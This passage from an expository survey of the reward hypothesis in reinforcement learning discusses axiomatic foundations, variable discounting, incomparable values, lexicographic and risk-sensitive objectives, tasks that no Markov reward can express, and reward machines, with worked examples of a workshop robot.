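Alice's preferences also determine the discount. If she scores one step of sweeping at 1 and two steps at 1.9, then γ for sweeping is 0.9. Bowling and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. With 10 observations and 4 actions, Alice has to supply break-even odds for each of the 40 possible steps and for each of those steps done twice. If her answers satisfy the axioms, the algorithm can use them to calculate rewards and discounts that score every longer history. The calculation divides by the score of the single step, so a step that scores 0 needs a different comparison.

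### What the theorem assumes about goals

Bowling and colleagues have published a formalisation of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so the derivation of a reward from the axioms is secure. The assumptions that turn Sutton's informal sentence into mathematics are easier to dispute.

One assumption is that goals are preferences over finite histories. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already objected to comparing histories because they record only what happened, not what could have happened. Suppose a driver overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody. To judge the drive by what could have happened, we have to assume something about how the driver would have handled an oncoming car. Pitis avoids this assumption by comparing pairs of a starting state and a policy, which cover everything that might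 happen, but admits that people would find it hard to state preferences over such pairs.

Another assumption is that, when interactions never end, Alice prefers one policy to another if, from some step onwards, she always prefers the histories it has produced so far. Without discounting, suppose one policy's running total alternates between 2 and 0 forever while another's stays at 1. Neither total stays above the other, so the policies are incomparable, even though Alice can compare any two finite histories. Bowling and colleagues present this rule as one simple option among several. It has the advantage of covering average reward, since a policy that earns more per step on average eventually has the higher total.

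Whose goal it is also determines which histories the theorem applies to. If the goal is the agent's own, the agent must be able to compute the reward from its latest observation and action. If the goal is a designer's, the histories are those the designer sees. If Alice notices damage to the machines and the robot's camera misses it, her reward can still depend on that damage. Her observations can also include a running record of past events, which allows some history-dependent goals to satisfy the fifth axiom.

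Bowling and colleagues have the designer apply the discount before sending the reward, so the agent still receives a single number. At γ = 0.9, the robot would receive 1, then 0.9, then 0.81 for sweeping the same floor. A reward that is Markov to the designer may therefore not look Markov to the robot.

### Why the discount may vary

Pitis shows that some reasonable preferences require a discount that varies from step to step. In one example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths, which have utilities of 100, 0 and 50. It can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that combine paths, and proves that no MDP with three states and a fixed discount fits all seven utilities. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the best policy give two of the parallel paths utilities of −30 and −20, which reverses their order.

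These utilities are rational by Pitis's standards, which are the four classical axioms and three more. First, policies that lead to the same behaviour must be equally good. Second, plans for what to do after an action must agree with the agent's preferences once it has taken that action. Third, what happens far enough in the future must make almost no difference.

These axioms allow the discount factor for some steps to be greater than 1. Suppose an inspector enters the workshop, and Alice cares twice as much about how the robot works from then on, although nothing the robot observes later shows that the inspector is there. The inspector's arrival then has a factor of 2. (If the state recorded the inspector's presence, Alice could double the later rewards instead.) Earlier work in economics had ruled out factors above 1 because repeating such a step would multiply the value of whatever followed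 without limit. Pitis replies that this matters only if the step can repeat. A chess game has only one opening move, for example, so a chess program doesn't need a preference about playing it three times in a row.

Ordinary rewards with a fixed discount can still identify the best policy. For any discount below 1, Pitis constructs the only reward that keeps the best policy optimal and gives it the right value. The cliff example shows that this reward can rank worse policies in the wrong order, so it expresses the preference in the optimal-policy sense but not the ranking sense. Pitis considers this potentially serious because an agent may never find the best policy, a reason Subramani and colleagues also gave later.

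Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive a similar formula from one extra axiom, which they call memorylessness. It requires that the past never changes which of two futures is better. The preference between futures is therefore the same with or without step t before them, so the scores in the two cases represent the same preference. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, these scores can differ only in their zero and unit. The change of zero is the reward for t, and the change of unit multiplies everything that follows.

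Writing a preference as a plain sum of rewards requires additivity, which is a stronger condition than memorylessness and makes every multiplier 1. Path-obliviousness is stronger still and applies to goals where only the result matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess and freestyle swimming as examples, in contrast to diving and figure skating, where the performance itself counts.

| Condition added to the four axioms | Score of a history |
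| --- | --- |
| None | Any number for each history |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), where m(t) is any positive number |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(final state) − φ(starting state), for some function φ |

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues prove that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may be any positive number, and to additivity if γ(t) is always 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh assume that the agent moves through the states of a Markov process. The main advance by Bowling and colleagues is a broader scope that includes any environment in which the agent receives observations, as well as a designer's goals. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the axiomatic method to policies that are deliberately kept partly random.

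### Values that nobody can compare

The theorem supports the reward hypothesis only if real goals satisfy the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions completeness, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of whether some values can be compared at all. There may be no common scale for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and breakfast.

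Having no common scale for two options is easily confused with indifference, but a small improvement to one option can distinguish them. If you are exactly indifferent between the walk and the breakfast, then by transitivity you should prefer the breakfast when it comes with a free coffee. If you still have no preference, you weren't indifferent between the original options.

An agent has to do something, so it will end up choosing between the two options, but a forced choice doesn't show that either was better. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh regard many ways of stating goals as incomplete preferences, which a designer can usually complete in more than one way. A reward can then respect every comparison Alice makes, but it will also rank the pairs she left open, so someone has to decide how to rank them.

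*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* makes a different objection to completeness, based on evolution. Grass and grasshoppers live in different niches, and no fact makes one better than the other. The paper treats survival through reproduction as the ultimate goal of living things, and concludes that this goal gives no complete ranking and therefore no scalar reward. This is less convincing than Chang's examples because nobody holds the preference in question. Evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers without choosing between them, and a particular grasshopper might still have complete preferences about where to feed.

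### Priorities that allow no trade-off

Continuity fails if one thing matters infinitely more than another. Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that if a preference satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity, expected scores can still represent it, but each score is a list of numbers. We compare two lists by their first numbers, and move on to the next only if those are equal. These preferences are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words in the same way.

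*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to sequences of steps and describes a simple case that needs exactly two numbers. Under its "Safety First" axiom, any lottery with a chance of one terrible outcome, however small, is worse than any lottery without it, which violates continuity. The first number in the score is the probability of staying safe, minus 1, and the second measures everything else.

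Suppose the robot can make 10 parts a day with no risk, or 20 with a one in a million chance of killing someone. With a reward of 1 per part, the penalty for a death must be more than 10 million for the safe policy to have the higher expected return. If the chance is one in a billion, the penalty must exceed 10 billion. No finite penalty is large enough for every possible risk. However, a suitable penalty may exist in a known, fixed environment, and Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a single-number reward may then be enough.

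A drawback of absolute priority is that the second number would hardly ever matter, because almost any two actions in a real workshop differ slightly in how likely they are to hurt someone. A robot with these preferences would stand still all day if moving raised the risk by one in a trillion. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives that allow no trade-off may be uncommon in practice.

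Shakerinava and colleagues prove that even without continuity, a finite MDP with suitable discounting has a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state. Such a policy may not exist when the designer sets a limit on some expected cost, because that goal can violate independence as well as continuity.

### Are real numbers the wrong kind of number?

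Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argues that the problem is the use of real numbers as rewards. If you keep adding the same positive amount to a real number, you eventually pass any other real number. Suppose a robotic surgeon can make an endless series of errors, each significantly worse than the last but all significantly better than killing the patient. If the first error carries a penalty of at least 1, each later penalty is at least 1 larger than the one before, and the penalty for death is a million, then the penalty for the millionth error is at least as large as the penalty for death. Any larger finite penalty for death would also be matched after enough errors.

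In Alexander's mathematical example, an agent writes down theories and earns more reward for stronger ones. One sequence of theories starts with the standard axioms of arithmetic, and each later theory adds the statement that the previous one is consistent. Each theory is significantly stronger than the last, yet there is another theory significantly stronger than all of them.

Real numbers can still put these examples in the right order. The errors could have penalties of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, with a penalty of 2 for death. Alexander recognises this, but objects that the differences between successive errors soon become negligible, which misleads the agent. Whether the agent is misled depends on how Alice would gamble. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the difference between two scores reflects the odds at which someone would accept a bet. If Alice's odds match the shrinking differences,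 these penalties represent her preferences exactly. If her odds imply that each error is worse than the last by at least some fixed amount, then no finite penalty is large enough for death, and her preferences violate continuity. Alexander's argument is then another case of the problem Hausner studied.

Very large finite rewards can't always replace infinite ones. In another of Alexander's examples, a red button always gives a reward of 1, while a blue button gives an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th, 16th press and so on, and nothing in between. Suppose we replace each infinite reward with a million. After the blue button's 1,048,576th press, the agent needs another 1,048,576 presses to get the next million, so the red button gives more reward per press. The designer could make each of the blue button's rewards larger than the last, but Alexander replies that this requires already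 knowing the correct behaviour.

Alexander concludes that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards will probably not produce artificial general intelligence, since a general intelligence should at least be able to attempt such tasks. This goes further than the argument supports. Although the examples show that a real-valued reward cannot measure success at these tasks in the required way, an agent trained on other real-valued rewards might still be able to write a stronger theory when asked. As remedies, Alexander suggests training agents on comparisons instead of numbers, or using number systems that contain infinite quantities. In the simplest of these systems, numbers are compared one coefficient at a time, like Hausner's lists.

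### Irrational choices and rational goals

Psychologists and economists have found many cases in which people's choices violate the axioms. Abel and colleagues mention the Allais paradox, which Maurice Allais described in 1953, as a challenge to independence. In a common version, people first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. When they are then offered either an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, many of the same people prefer the $5 million gamble.

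No score fits both choices. Both options in the first pair include an 89% chance of $1 million. Replacing this with an 89% chance of nothing turns the first pair into the second. By independence, this replacement shouldn't change anyone's preference.

Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from how someone behaves while pursuing it. For example, a chess player who blunders still wants to win. Pitis similarly accepts that the standard model of discounting describes human behaviour poorly, but doesn't take this as evidence against discounting as a standard of rationality.

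This reply works for slips and miscalculations. It is weaker if someone understands the inconsistency in the Allais paradox and stands by both choices, perhaps because they would bitterly regret turning down a guaranteed million and getting nothing. Their goal then seems to include something that independence rules out. We could restore independence by including regret in the description of each outcome, so that "nothing, after turning down a guaranteed million" is worse than "nothing". But if we may redescribe outcomes whenever an axiom fails, the axioms no longer exclude very much.

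### Reward as one language among several

Abel and Ho treat the theorem as describing what one language for goals can express. Their 2026 article lists eleven such languages, including average reward, lexicographic reward, temporal logic and programs that produce rewards. Most can express goals that no Markov reward can. They also note that a language can be useful without being more expressive. For example, methods that predict the whole distribution of returns represent the same preferences as ordinary reward but can help an agent generalise.

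They suggest that the field uses its standard way of combining rewards largely because it is convenient. Under the equation u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), an agent can work out the value of a long future from the value of a slightly shorter one, and many efficient algorithms depend on this. Average reward is harder to compute. If we start from preferences instead, we have to ask how long a description of them would be and how hard they are to work with, questions that most of the axiomatic work ignores.

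Languages also differ in how easily goals combine. Abel and Ho's example is someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury. If finishing earns 1 and staying uninjured earns 1, adding the rewards gives the same total to a runner who finishes injured and to someone who stays at home. Rewarding the combined goal requires a reward for doing both. Abel and Ho point to work by Geraud Nangue Tasse and colleagues showing that, under a few assumptions, designers can combine reward-based goals using "and", "or" and "not".

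## Tasks that no reward on the latest step can express

Suppose the workshop robot works a morning shift and an evening shift. In each shift it can either sweep the floor or oil the machines. Alice wants both jobs done every day, in either order. The state is the shift, and evening follows morning whatever the robot does. No Markov reward can express this task.

### One job in each shift

Abel and colleagues use an abstract version of this task as their main counterexample. There are four deterministic policies, which we can name by their morning and evening jobs. Alice accepts sweep–oil and oil–sweep, but not sweep–sweep or oil–oil. Because the robot's choice of job has no effect on the next state, the return splits into two parts:

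return = f₀(a₀) + f₁(a₁)

Here a₀ and a₁ are the morning and evening jobs, and f₀ and f₁ are the discounted totals of the rewards for doing them day after day. The task makes two demands on f₁:

- Sweep–oil must beat sweep–sweep. Their mornings are identical, so f₁(oil) > f₁(sweep).
- Oil–sweep must beat oil–oil. Their mornings are also identical, so f₁(sweep) > f₁(oil).

No reward can meet both demands because, as with the robot circling an obstacle, the right action depends on earlier actions.

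Abel and colleagues prove that this failure can occur for three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. The two shifts give an example of each. Alice can list the two policies she accepts, rank them above the other two, or rank the four possible first days in the same way. Changing the discount or the transitions between states doesn't prevent the failure.

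### Searching for a reward

For a known, finite environment, Alice doesn't have to find such contradictions by hand, because Abel and colleagues give a procedure that either finds a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists. A policy's return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's reward times the discounted number of times the policy uses that pair. At γ = 0.9, for example, sweep–oil has a discounted count of 5.26 for "sweep in the morning" and 4.74 for "oil in the evening". A computer can calculate these counts before anyone chooses a reward, so each requirement that one policy beat another becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming can then solve the inequalities or show that they conflict.

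When Alice supplies a set of acceptable policies, comparing each of them with every other policy would take too long. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are about a million deterministic policies. The procedure compares the acceptable policies only with their neighbours, which differ from an acceptable policy in a single state. Each acceptable policy has at most 30 of these. This is enough because any policy in an MDP can be made optimal by changing one state at a time without ever lowering the return. If the acceptable policies beat all their unacceptable neighbours, the optimal policy must be acceptable. The path from any unacceptable policy to the optimal one then passes through one of those neighbours, so the unacceptable policy is no better than that neighbour and therefore worse than the acceptable policies.

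The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the length of Alice's list, but a full ranking of a million policies is a very long list. The procedure must also be able to use any number as a reward. If Alice allows only a fixed, finite set of values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard. Abel and colleagues prove this by turning a version of SAT into a search for rewards.

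They also used the procedure to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. Their standard environment had four states, three actions and a discount of 0.95. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether a reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets. More sets were expressible when the acceptable policies didn't have to tie, and fewer were when the sets were larger or their policies differed more. So inexpressible tasks are not just rare, contrived cases. However, people don't choose their goals by drawing policies at random, and Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may be specific to their environments.

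In a second experiment, an agent had to cross the earlier grid with the goal square and the fire, with a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, an agent following either one made only moves that could not lead into it and relied on slips to make progress. Abel and colleagues computed a reward for this task and trained agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes, the agents quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, they learned more slowly and settled on slightly different policies. The comparison is biased towards the computed reward, because that reward was derived from the policies the agents had to find.

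### A preference about a state the robot never reaches

The other counterexample from Abel and colleagues can be set in the two-room building. Suppose Alice accepts only a robot that sweeps the hallway forever and *would* assemble carefully if it were in the workshop. She rejects one that also sweeps forever but would assemble hastily. Neither robot ever enters the workshop, so every reward gives them the same return.

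Bowling and colleagues reply that this preference is outside the kind they study, because they assume that Alice compares policies by the histories they produce, and these two policies produce the same histories. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, similarly excludes such tasks as inconsistent.

This reply is convincing if only outcomes matter, but Alice might reasonably care how the robot would behave if someone carried it into the workshop. Giving the robot a memory won't help, because the two robots have the same past. She can make the difference between them affect their returns by starting one run in a hundred in the workshop. With the original rewards and γ = 0.9, the careful robot's average return is then 10.1 and the hasty one's is 10.05.

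### Remembering the morning

Bowling and colleagues respond differently to the case of the two shifts. The policies in this case do produce different histories, but the preference violates temporal γ-indifference because the morning job reverses the ranking of the evening jobs. They point out that adding information to the state can fix this.

If the evening state records what the robot did that morning, there are three states: morning, evening after sweeping, and evening after oiling. The robot can then receive a reward of 1 in the evening for doing the job not yet done, and 0 for everything else. At γ = 0.9, sweep–oil and oil–sweep both return 4.74, while the other two policies return 0. This reward is Markov in the new states and also meets the strict condition.

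Alice can also record the morning's job herself without showing the record to the robot. If she assigns rewards by the same rule, the four policies have the same returns as before, even if the robot sees only which shift it is. The robot can follow sweep–oil without remembering anything. Learning may be harder, though, because the robot sometimes gets 1 for sweeping in the evening and sometimes 0, and nothing it observes explains the difference.

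Miura expresses the task without memory by using several rewards and setting a minimum total for each. In his example, oiling earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, while sweeping earns 0 on both. A policy is acceptable if its first total is at least 2 and its second is at least −8. At γ = 0.9, the first totals are 0 for sweep–sweep, 4.74 for sweep–oil, 5.26 for oil–sweep and 10 for oil–oil. The first minimum rules out sweep–sweep and the second rules out oil–oil.

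Miura proves that this works for any set of deterministic policies, apart from the inconsistent ones above, with at most one reward for each unacceptable policy. That could mean a million rewards in an environment with 10 states and 4 actions. The result also doesn't extend to all policies that choose at random. A robot that tosses a coin in each shift has a first total of 5, so it passes, although it leaves one of the jobs undone on half of all days. No other choice of rewards and minimums would exclude it while keeping the two acceptable policies, because it does each job in each shift exactly as often as those two do on average.

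### Goals with a constraint

In Miura's scheme, a policy only has to pass. More often, a designer wants to maximise one reward while keeping another above some limit. Suppose the first reward counts the parts the robot makes in a day, and the second measures the change in its battery charge. Alice wants as many parts as possible, as long as the change in charge averages at least 0. The robot can spend a day in three ways, with rewards A = (1, 0), B = (3, −1) and C = (0, 2).

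| Option | Average parts | Average change in charge | Meets the constraint? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 3 | −1 | No |
| Coin toss between A and C | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Coin toss between B and C | 1.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

Alice prefers A to B because B breaks the constraint. After an even mix with C, both options meet the constraint and the one containing B makes more parts, so her preference reverses. This violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example. Continuity fails too. Suppose another option, D = (0.5, 0), lies between A and B in Alice's ranking. No gamble between A and B is exactly as good as D, because any chance of B pushes the average charge below 0.

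Whether this counts against the goal or the axioms depends on what "averages" means. If the robot alternates between B and C on different days, it recharges what it uses. But if it tosses a coin once and gets B, the battery loses charge, and the plan was acceptable only because the coin could have landed the other way. Bowling and colleagues find it hard to defend a goal under which the right way to continue depends on events that could have happened but didn't.

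A natural single reward is the number of parts plus w times the change in charge. If Alice allows any gamble among the three days, the best plan is B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, which averages 2 parts and no change in charge. But B alone has the highest return when w is below 1, and C alone does when w is above 1. When w is exactly 1, B, C and every gamble between them return 2. The best plan is optimal in that case, but so is choosing B every time, which breaks the constraint.

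Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no cleverer combination would do better. They consider goals that rank policies by their expected returns on several rewards, and ask when a single Markov reward gives the same ranking of all policies, including random ones. If any such reward exists, then a weighted sum of the original rewards also works. The result resembles a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, which says that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Skalse and Abate go through four common goals:

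- maximise the rewards in strict order of priority;
- maximise whichever reward has the lowest expected return;
- meet as many minimum levels as possible;
- maximise one reward subject to a minimum on another.

None of these has an equivalent Markov reward except in degenerate cases, such as when the same reward is always the lowest.

The second goal shows why. Suppose one policy has expected returns of 4 and 0 on two rewards, another has 0 and 4, and a third tosses a fair coin at the start to decide which of them to follow. The third policy's expected return is 2 on each reward, so its lowest is 2, against 0 for the others. But under any single reward, its expected return is the average of the other two policies' expected returns, so it can't beat both.

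Memory doesn't solve this. Alice could record both totals and give the smaller one as the reward at the end of each run, but the coin-tossing policy would then earn 0, because one of its totals is 0 on every run. That reward expresses the different goal of doing well on both rewards in every run. Likewise, memory lets a reward penalise each run in which the battery ends below its starting charge, but it doesn't let a reward penalise a plan for ending below that charge on average.

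### Risk and the running total

Suppose Alice prefers a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model such caution with a utility function in which each extra unit adds less than the one before. A Markov reward can't express this when the units arrive one at a time, because the reward for the second unit is the same whether or not the first one arrived.

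Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards with the same discount of at least 0.5 put all sequences of states and actions in the same order, then each return equals the other times a positive constant, plus another constant. Such a change has no effect on attitudes to risk, so no Markov reward can express any of the standard cautious utility functions (exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic). The theorem covers all sequences, including those that a particular environment rules out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a reward can transform the return in any way in a branching environment where only one path leads to each final state, because the whole past can then be worked out from the state.

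Another common way to discourage risk is to subtract a penalty for variance. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, and then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. The objective is the mean of the total minus λ times its variance. With even odds and λ = 3, the scores are:

| Second reward chosen | Mean | Variance | Mean − 3 × variance |
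| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| The opposite of the first reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 after a 0, and a coin toss after a 1 | 1.25 | 0.1875 | 0.69 |

In general, always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − λ/4, while choosing the opposite of the first reward scores 1, so the second policy is better when λ is above 2. To follow it, the agent must remember the first reward. With a Markov reward, there is always an optimal policy that ignores the past, so no such reward can make that memory necessary unless the state records the first reward.

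Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to temporal γ-indifference and say that a larger state overcomes it. This is true of the best policy, because once the state records the first reward, a reward of 1 for the opposite choice makes the right policy optimal. But a larger state still doesn't let a reward reproduce the objective's whole ranking of policies. The last policy in the table is halfway between choosing the opposite and always choosing 1, so under any reward its expected return lies halfway between theirs, yet the objective gives it a score of 0.69, which is below both. The objective also ranks a certain total of 0 above an even chance of 0 or 1, which scores −0.25. That violates independence, so no history-based reward can represent the objective either.

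Alice avoids the problem if she instead fixes a target total, such as 1, and penalises the squared distance from it. Each run then has a score of its own. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, show how little memory such goals require. They add to the state a quantity called the *stock*, which is a starting value plus the rewards so far. Without discounting, if f is the utility of the final stock, the new reward for each step is

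f(stock after the step) − f(stock before the step).

This is the change-in-score reward from earlier, but computed from the running total of rewards instead of the whole history. After 20 steps that each give a reward of 0 or 1, there are about a million possible sequences of rewards but only 21 possible totals.

Suppose the robot should collect exactly three apples. The stock starts at −3 and rises by 1 with each apple, and f(x) = −|x|. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each of the first three apples, which bring the stock closer to 0, and −1 for each one after that. If the stock starts at −2 instead, the same reward favours collecting exactly two. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a neural network in this way on a small grid where one corner gave a reward of 2 and another gave −1. They then requested different discounted returns from the same trained agent by changing its starting stock.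 When they requested returns of 7, 5 and 3, the average returns over 30 training runs were 6.95, 4.98 and 3.00.

With discounting, the stock must also be divided by γ at each step to offset the shrinking value of later rewards, so the new stock is (old stock + reward)/γ. The utility must rank options the same way after every value is multiplied by γ. Distance from zero meets this requirement, but "the probability of exceeding the target by at least 5" doesn't, because the margin of 5 stays fixed while the stock is rescaled.

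Conditional value-at-risk measures risk by the average return over the worst runs, for example the worst 10%. It can't be calculated by scoring each run separately and averaging the scores, because whether a run counts among the worst depends on the others. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that one can still find the best policy by choosing a suitable starting stock and then minimising the expected shortfall below zero. As with variance, the stock makes it possible to reward the best policy, but not to rank all policies correctly.

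Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that an objective has an equivalent reward on the larger state only if it is the average of some utility. The objective "any chance of a negative total is equally unacceptable" is not such an average, so it has no equivalent reward. Under a reward that penalises negative totals, a 1% chance of one is better than a 50% chance, but under this objective the two are equally bad. The planning method they propose, which tracks the whole distribution of returns, can still optimise this objective when runs have a maximum length and there is no discounting.

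### What the robot could have done

Alice might also tell the robot never to enter a room from which it can't get back to the hallway. The robot must remain able to go back, whether or not it ever does. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*, a term from philosophy for claims about what is possible or necessary.

If Alice knows the building, a Markov reward is enough. She can find every room the robot can't get back from and penalise entering it. She should penalise walking into the workshop if the door locks behind the robot, but not if it stays open, so the same step needs a different reward in each building. Skalse and Abate prove that a modal task has a suitable reward in each environment, but that no single reward works in all of them unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible.

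Skalse and Abate consider one reward per environment unsatisfactory, because the designer would have to analyse the environment in advance, and the appeal of reinforcement learning is that the agent can work in environments nobody has analysed. This objection is weaker when the agent trains in a simulator, since a program can then search for the rooms the agent cannot return from. But simulators contain mistakes, and they give this as a reason to want modal tasks, since a robot that avoids states *near* danger has some margin if the simulator underestimates a risk.

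Some failures across environments don't involve modality. Abel and colleagues describe two environments with the same two rooms and two buttons. In one, button 1 keeps the robot where it is and button 2 moves it to the other room, and in the other the buttons are swapped. The task is to press button 1 in the first room and button 2 in the second. The robot then ends up staying in the first room in one environment and in the second room in the other, so a reward that depends only on the room can't work in both. A reward that also depends on the button can, because it can be higher for the right presses. But such a reward can't solve Alice's problem with the door, where the right action depends on the building.

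### Which failures memory removes

A history-based reward can express any goal that amounts to maximising an average score over individual runs. The goals it cannot express therefore depend on things that no single run contains: how averages over many runs compare, how the robot would act in places it never goes, and what the environment would have allowed.

| Task | What memory achieves | What remains |
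| --- | --- | --- |
| One job in each shift | Expresses it fully, by recording the morning's job | Nothing |
| Utility of the total reward | Expresses it fully, by recording the running total | With discounting, the utility must suit the discount |
| Mean minus a variance penalty | Makes the best policy optimal | The ranking of other policies |
| A limit on an average | Expresses a penalty for each run that breaks the limit | The limit on the average itself |
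| Behaviour in a state never reached | Nothing | The robot has to visit the state |
| Staying able to return | Nothing | The reward has to depend on the environment |

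## Richer languages for objectives and which of them can be learned

There are far too many histories to list a reward for each one, so several research groups have developed compact languages for history-dependent objectives. Others have worked out how much experience an agent needs to do well at an objective in each language.

### A machine that remembers the key

Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. A reward machine is a finite automaton. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and certain events move it from one state to another. Each move also produces a reward.

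Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a corridor three squares long, with a key on the left square and a locked door on the right one. Its task is to fetch the key and then open the door. The machine needs three states:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No key | The robot reaches the key | Has key | 0 |
| Has key | The robot reaches the door | Done | 1 |
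| Done | Anything | Done | 0 |

Any other event leaves the machine's state unchanged and earns 0. The reward isn't Markov in the robot's position alone, because arriving at the door sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0. Pairing the position with the machine's state makes it Markov, because arriving at the door from (middle, has key) always earns 1 and arriving from (middle, no key) always earns 0. The corridor has 3 × 3 = 9 such pairs, and an ordinary learning algorithm can treat them as the states of an MDP. The best policy goes left from (middle, no key) and right from (middle, has key). At γ = 0.9 its return is 0.81, since the reward arrives on the third step.

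*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) uses this pairing to prove that its version of Q-learning converges to the best policy under the usual conditions. It also uses a technique from Toro Icarte's work to speed up learning. Suppose the robot walks to the door without the key and earns nothing. If it knows the machine, it can calculate that the same move with the key would have earned 1, and update its estimate for that case too. Each real step then updates an estimate for every state of the machine.

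To use an ordinary reward machine, someone must write a program that detects events such as "reached the door". Krug and Neider remove this requirement by letting the machine test the environment's state directly, with conditions on the robot's coordinates. Their algorithm can also infer the machine from experience. It starts with a single-state machine, and whenever the rewards contradict the current machine, it searches for one consistent with all the contradictory runs so far.

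Inferring a reward machine is harder if the rewards are noisy. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025, extending a 2022 paper) gives the example of an agent that must find equipment, dig up gold or platinum and take it to a market where prices vary. The same delivery may earn 0.95 one day and 1 the next. An algorithm that looks for a machine with exact rewards will either find none or build an enormous one that encodes the noise. Corazza and colleagues instead let each move of the machine produce a probability distribution over rewards. Their algorithm needs a bound on the noise in advance, but it doesn't have to recover the distributions exactly, because two machines with the same expected rewards have the same best policy.

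### What a finite machine cannot count

Symbolic and stochastic machines still have finitely many states, so neither can count without limit. Suppose Alice writes a machine with five states for the task of returning every borrowed tool. If the robot can borrow from 0 to 5 tools, there are six possible counts, so at least two of them must share a state. If those are 2 and 5, and the robot then returns two tools, the machine can't distinguish a finished job from one with three tools missing. Five states are enough if the robot never has more than four tools out at once, but no finite number is enough if there is no limit on how many it can borrow.

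Several extensions add memory. Counting reward automata (2024) have counters. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, a list in which the machine can read and remove only the latest entry. Alice can then require the robot to return its tools in the reverse of the order in which it borrowed them. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) builds reward machines from a language that engineers use to check running software. The language can store values in variables, so a short specification can require that a move north be followed by a move south of the same distance.

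The pairing still works with these machines, but there may now be infinitely many pairs, and an agent might never see the same pair twice. Donnelly and colleagues report that agents learn history-dependent tasks more effectively when they see the monitor's state than when they receive only rewards based on its verdicts. The robot with two shifts has the same difficulty when Alice hides the record of its morning job.

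### Combining the same rewards differently

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, leave the rewards alone and change how the agent combines them. The choice can determine which policy is best, as in this example:

| Policy | Rewards | Sum | Largest | Smallest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0, 8, 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 1, 5, 5 | 11 | 5 | 1 |

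Someone searching for a new drug may care only about the best compound found, and would choose B. Someone sending data through a network may care about the slowest link, and would choose A.

Tang and colleagues point out that an agent can compute many other summaries of its rewards the way it computes the usual return, one reward at a time. The discounted maximum, for example, is the larger of the next reward and γ times the discounted maximum of the rewards after it. Some summaries need more than one running number. For the mean, the agent keeps a count and a sum, and for the range it keeps the largest and smallest rewards. Tang and colleagues built these recursions into three standard learning algorithms and tested them on several tasks, including managing an investment portfolio for a high average return relative to its variability.

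Such recursions are easy to get wrong when rewards are random. Suppose the first reward is 1 and the second is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The larger reward is then 1 or 2, so it averages 1.5. Averaging each reward first and then taking the larger average gives only 1, because the second reward also averages 1. Tang and colleagues note that an early method for maximising the largest reward made this mistake.

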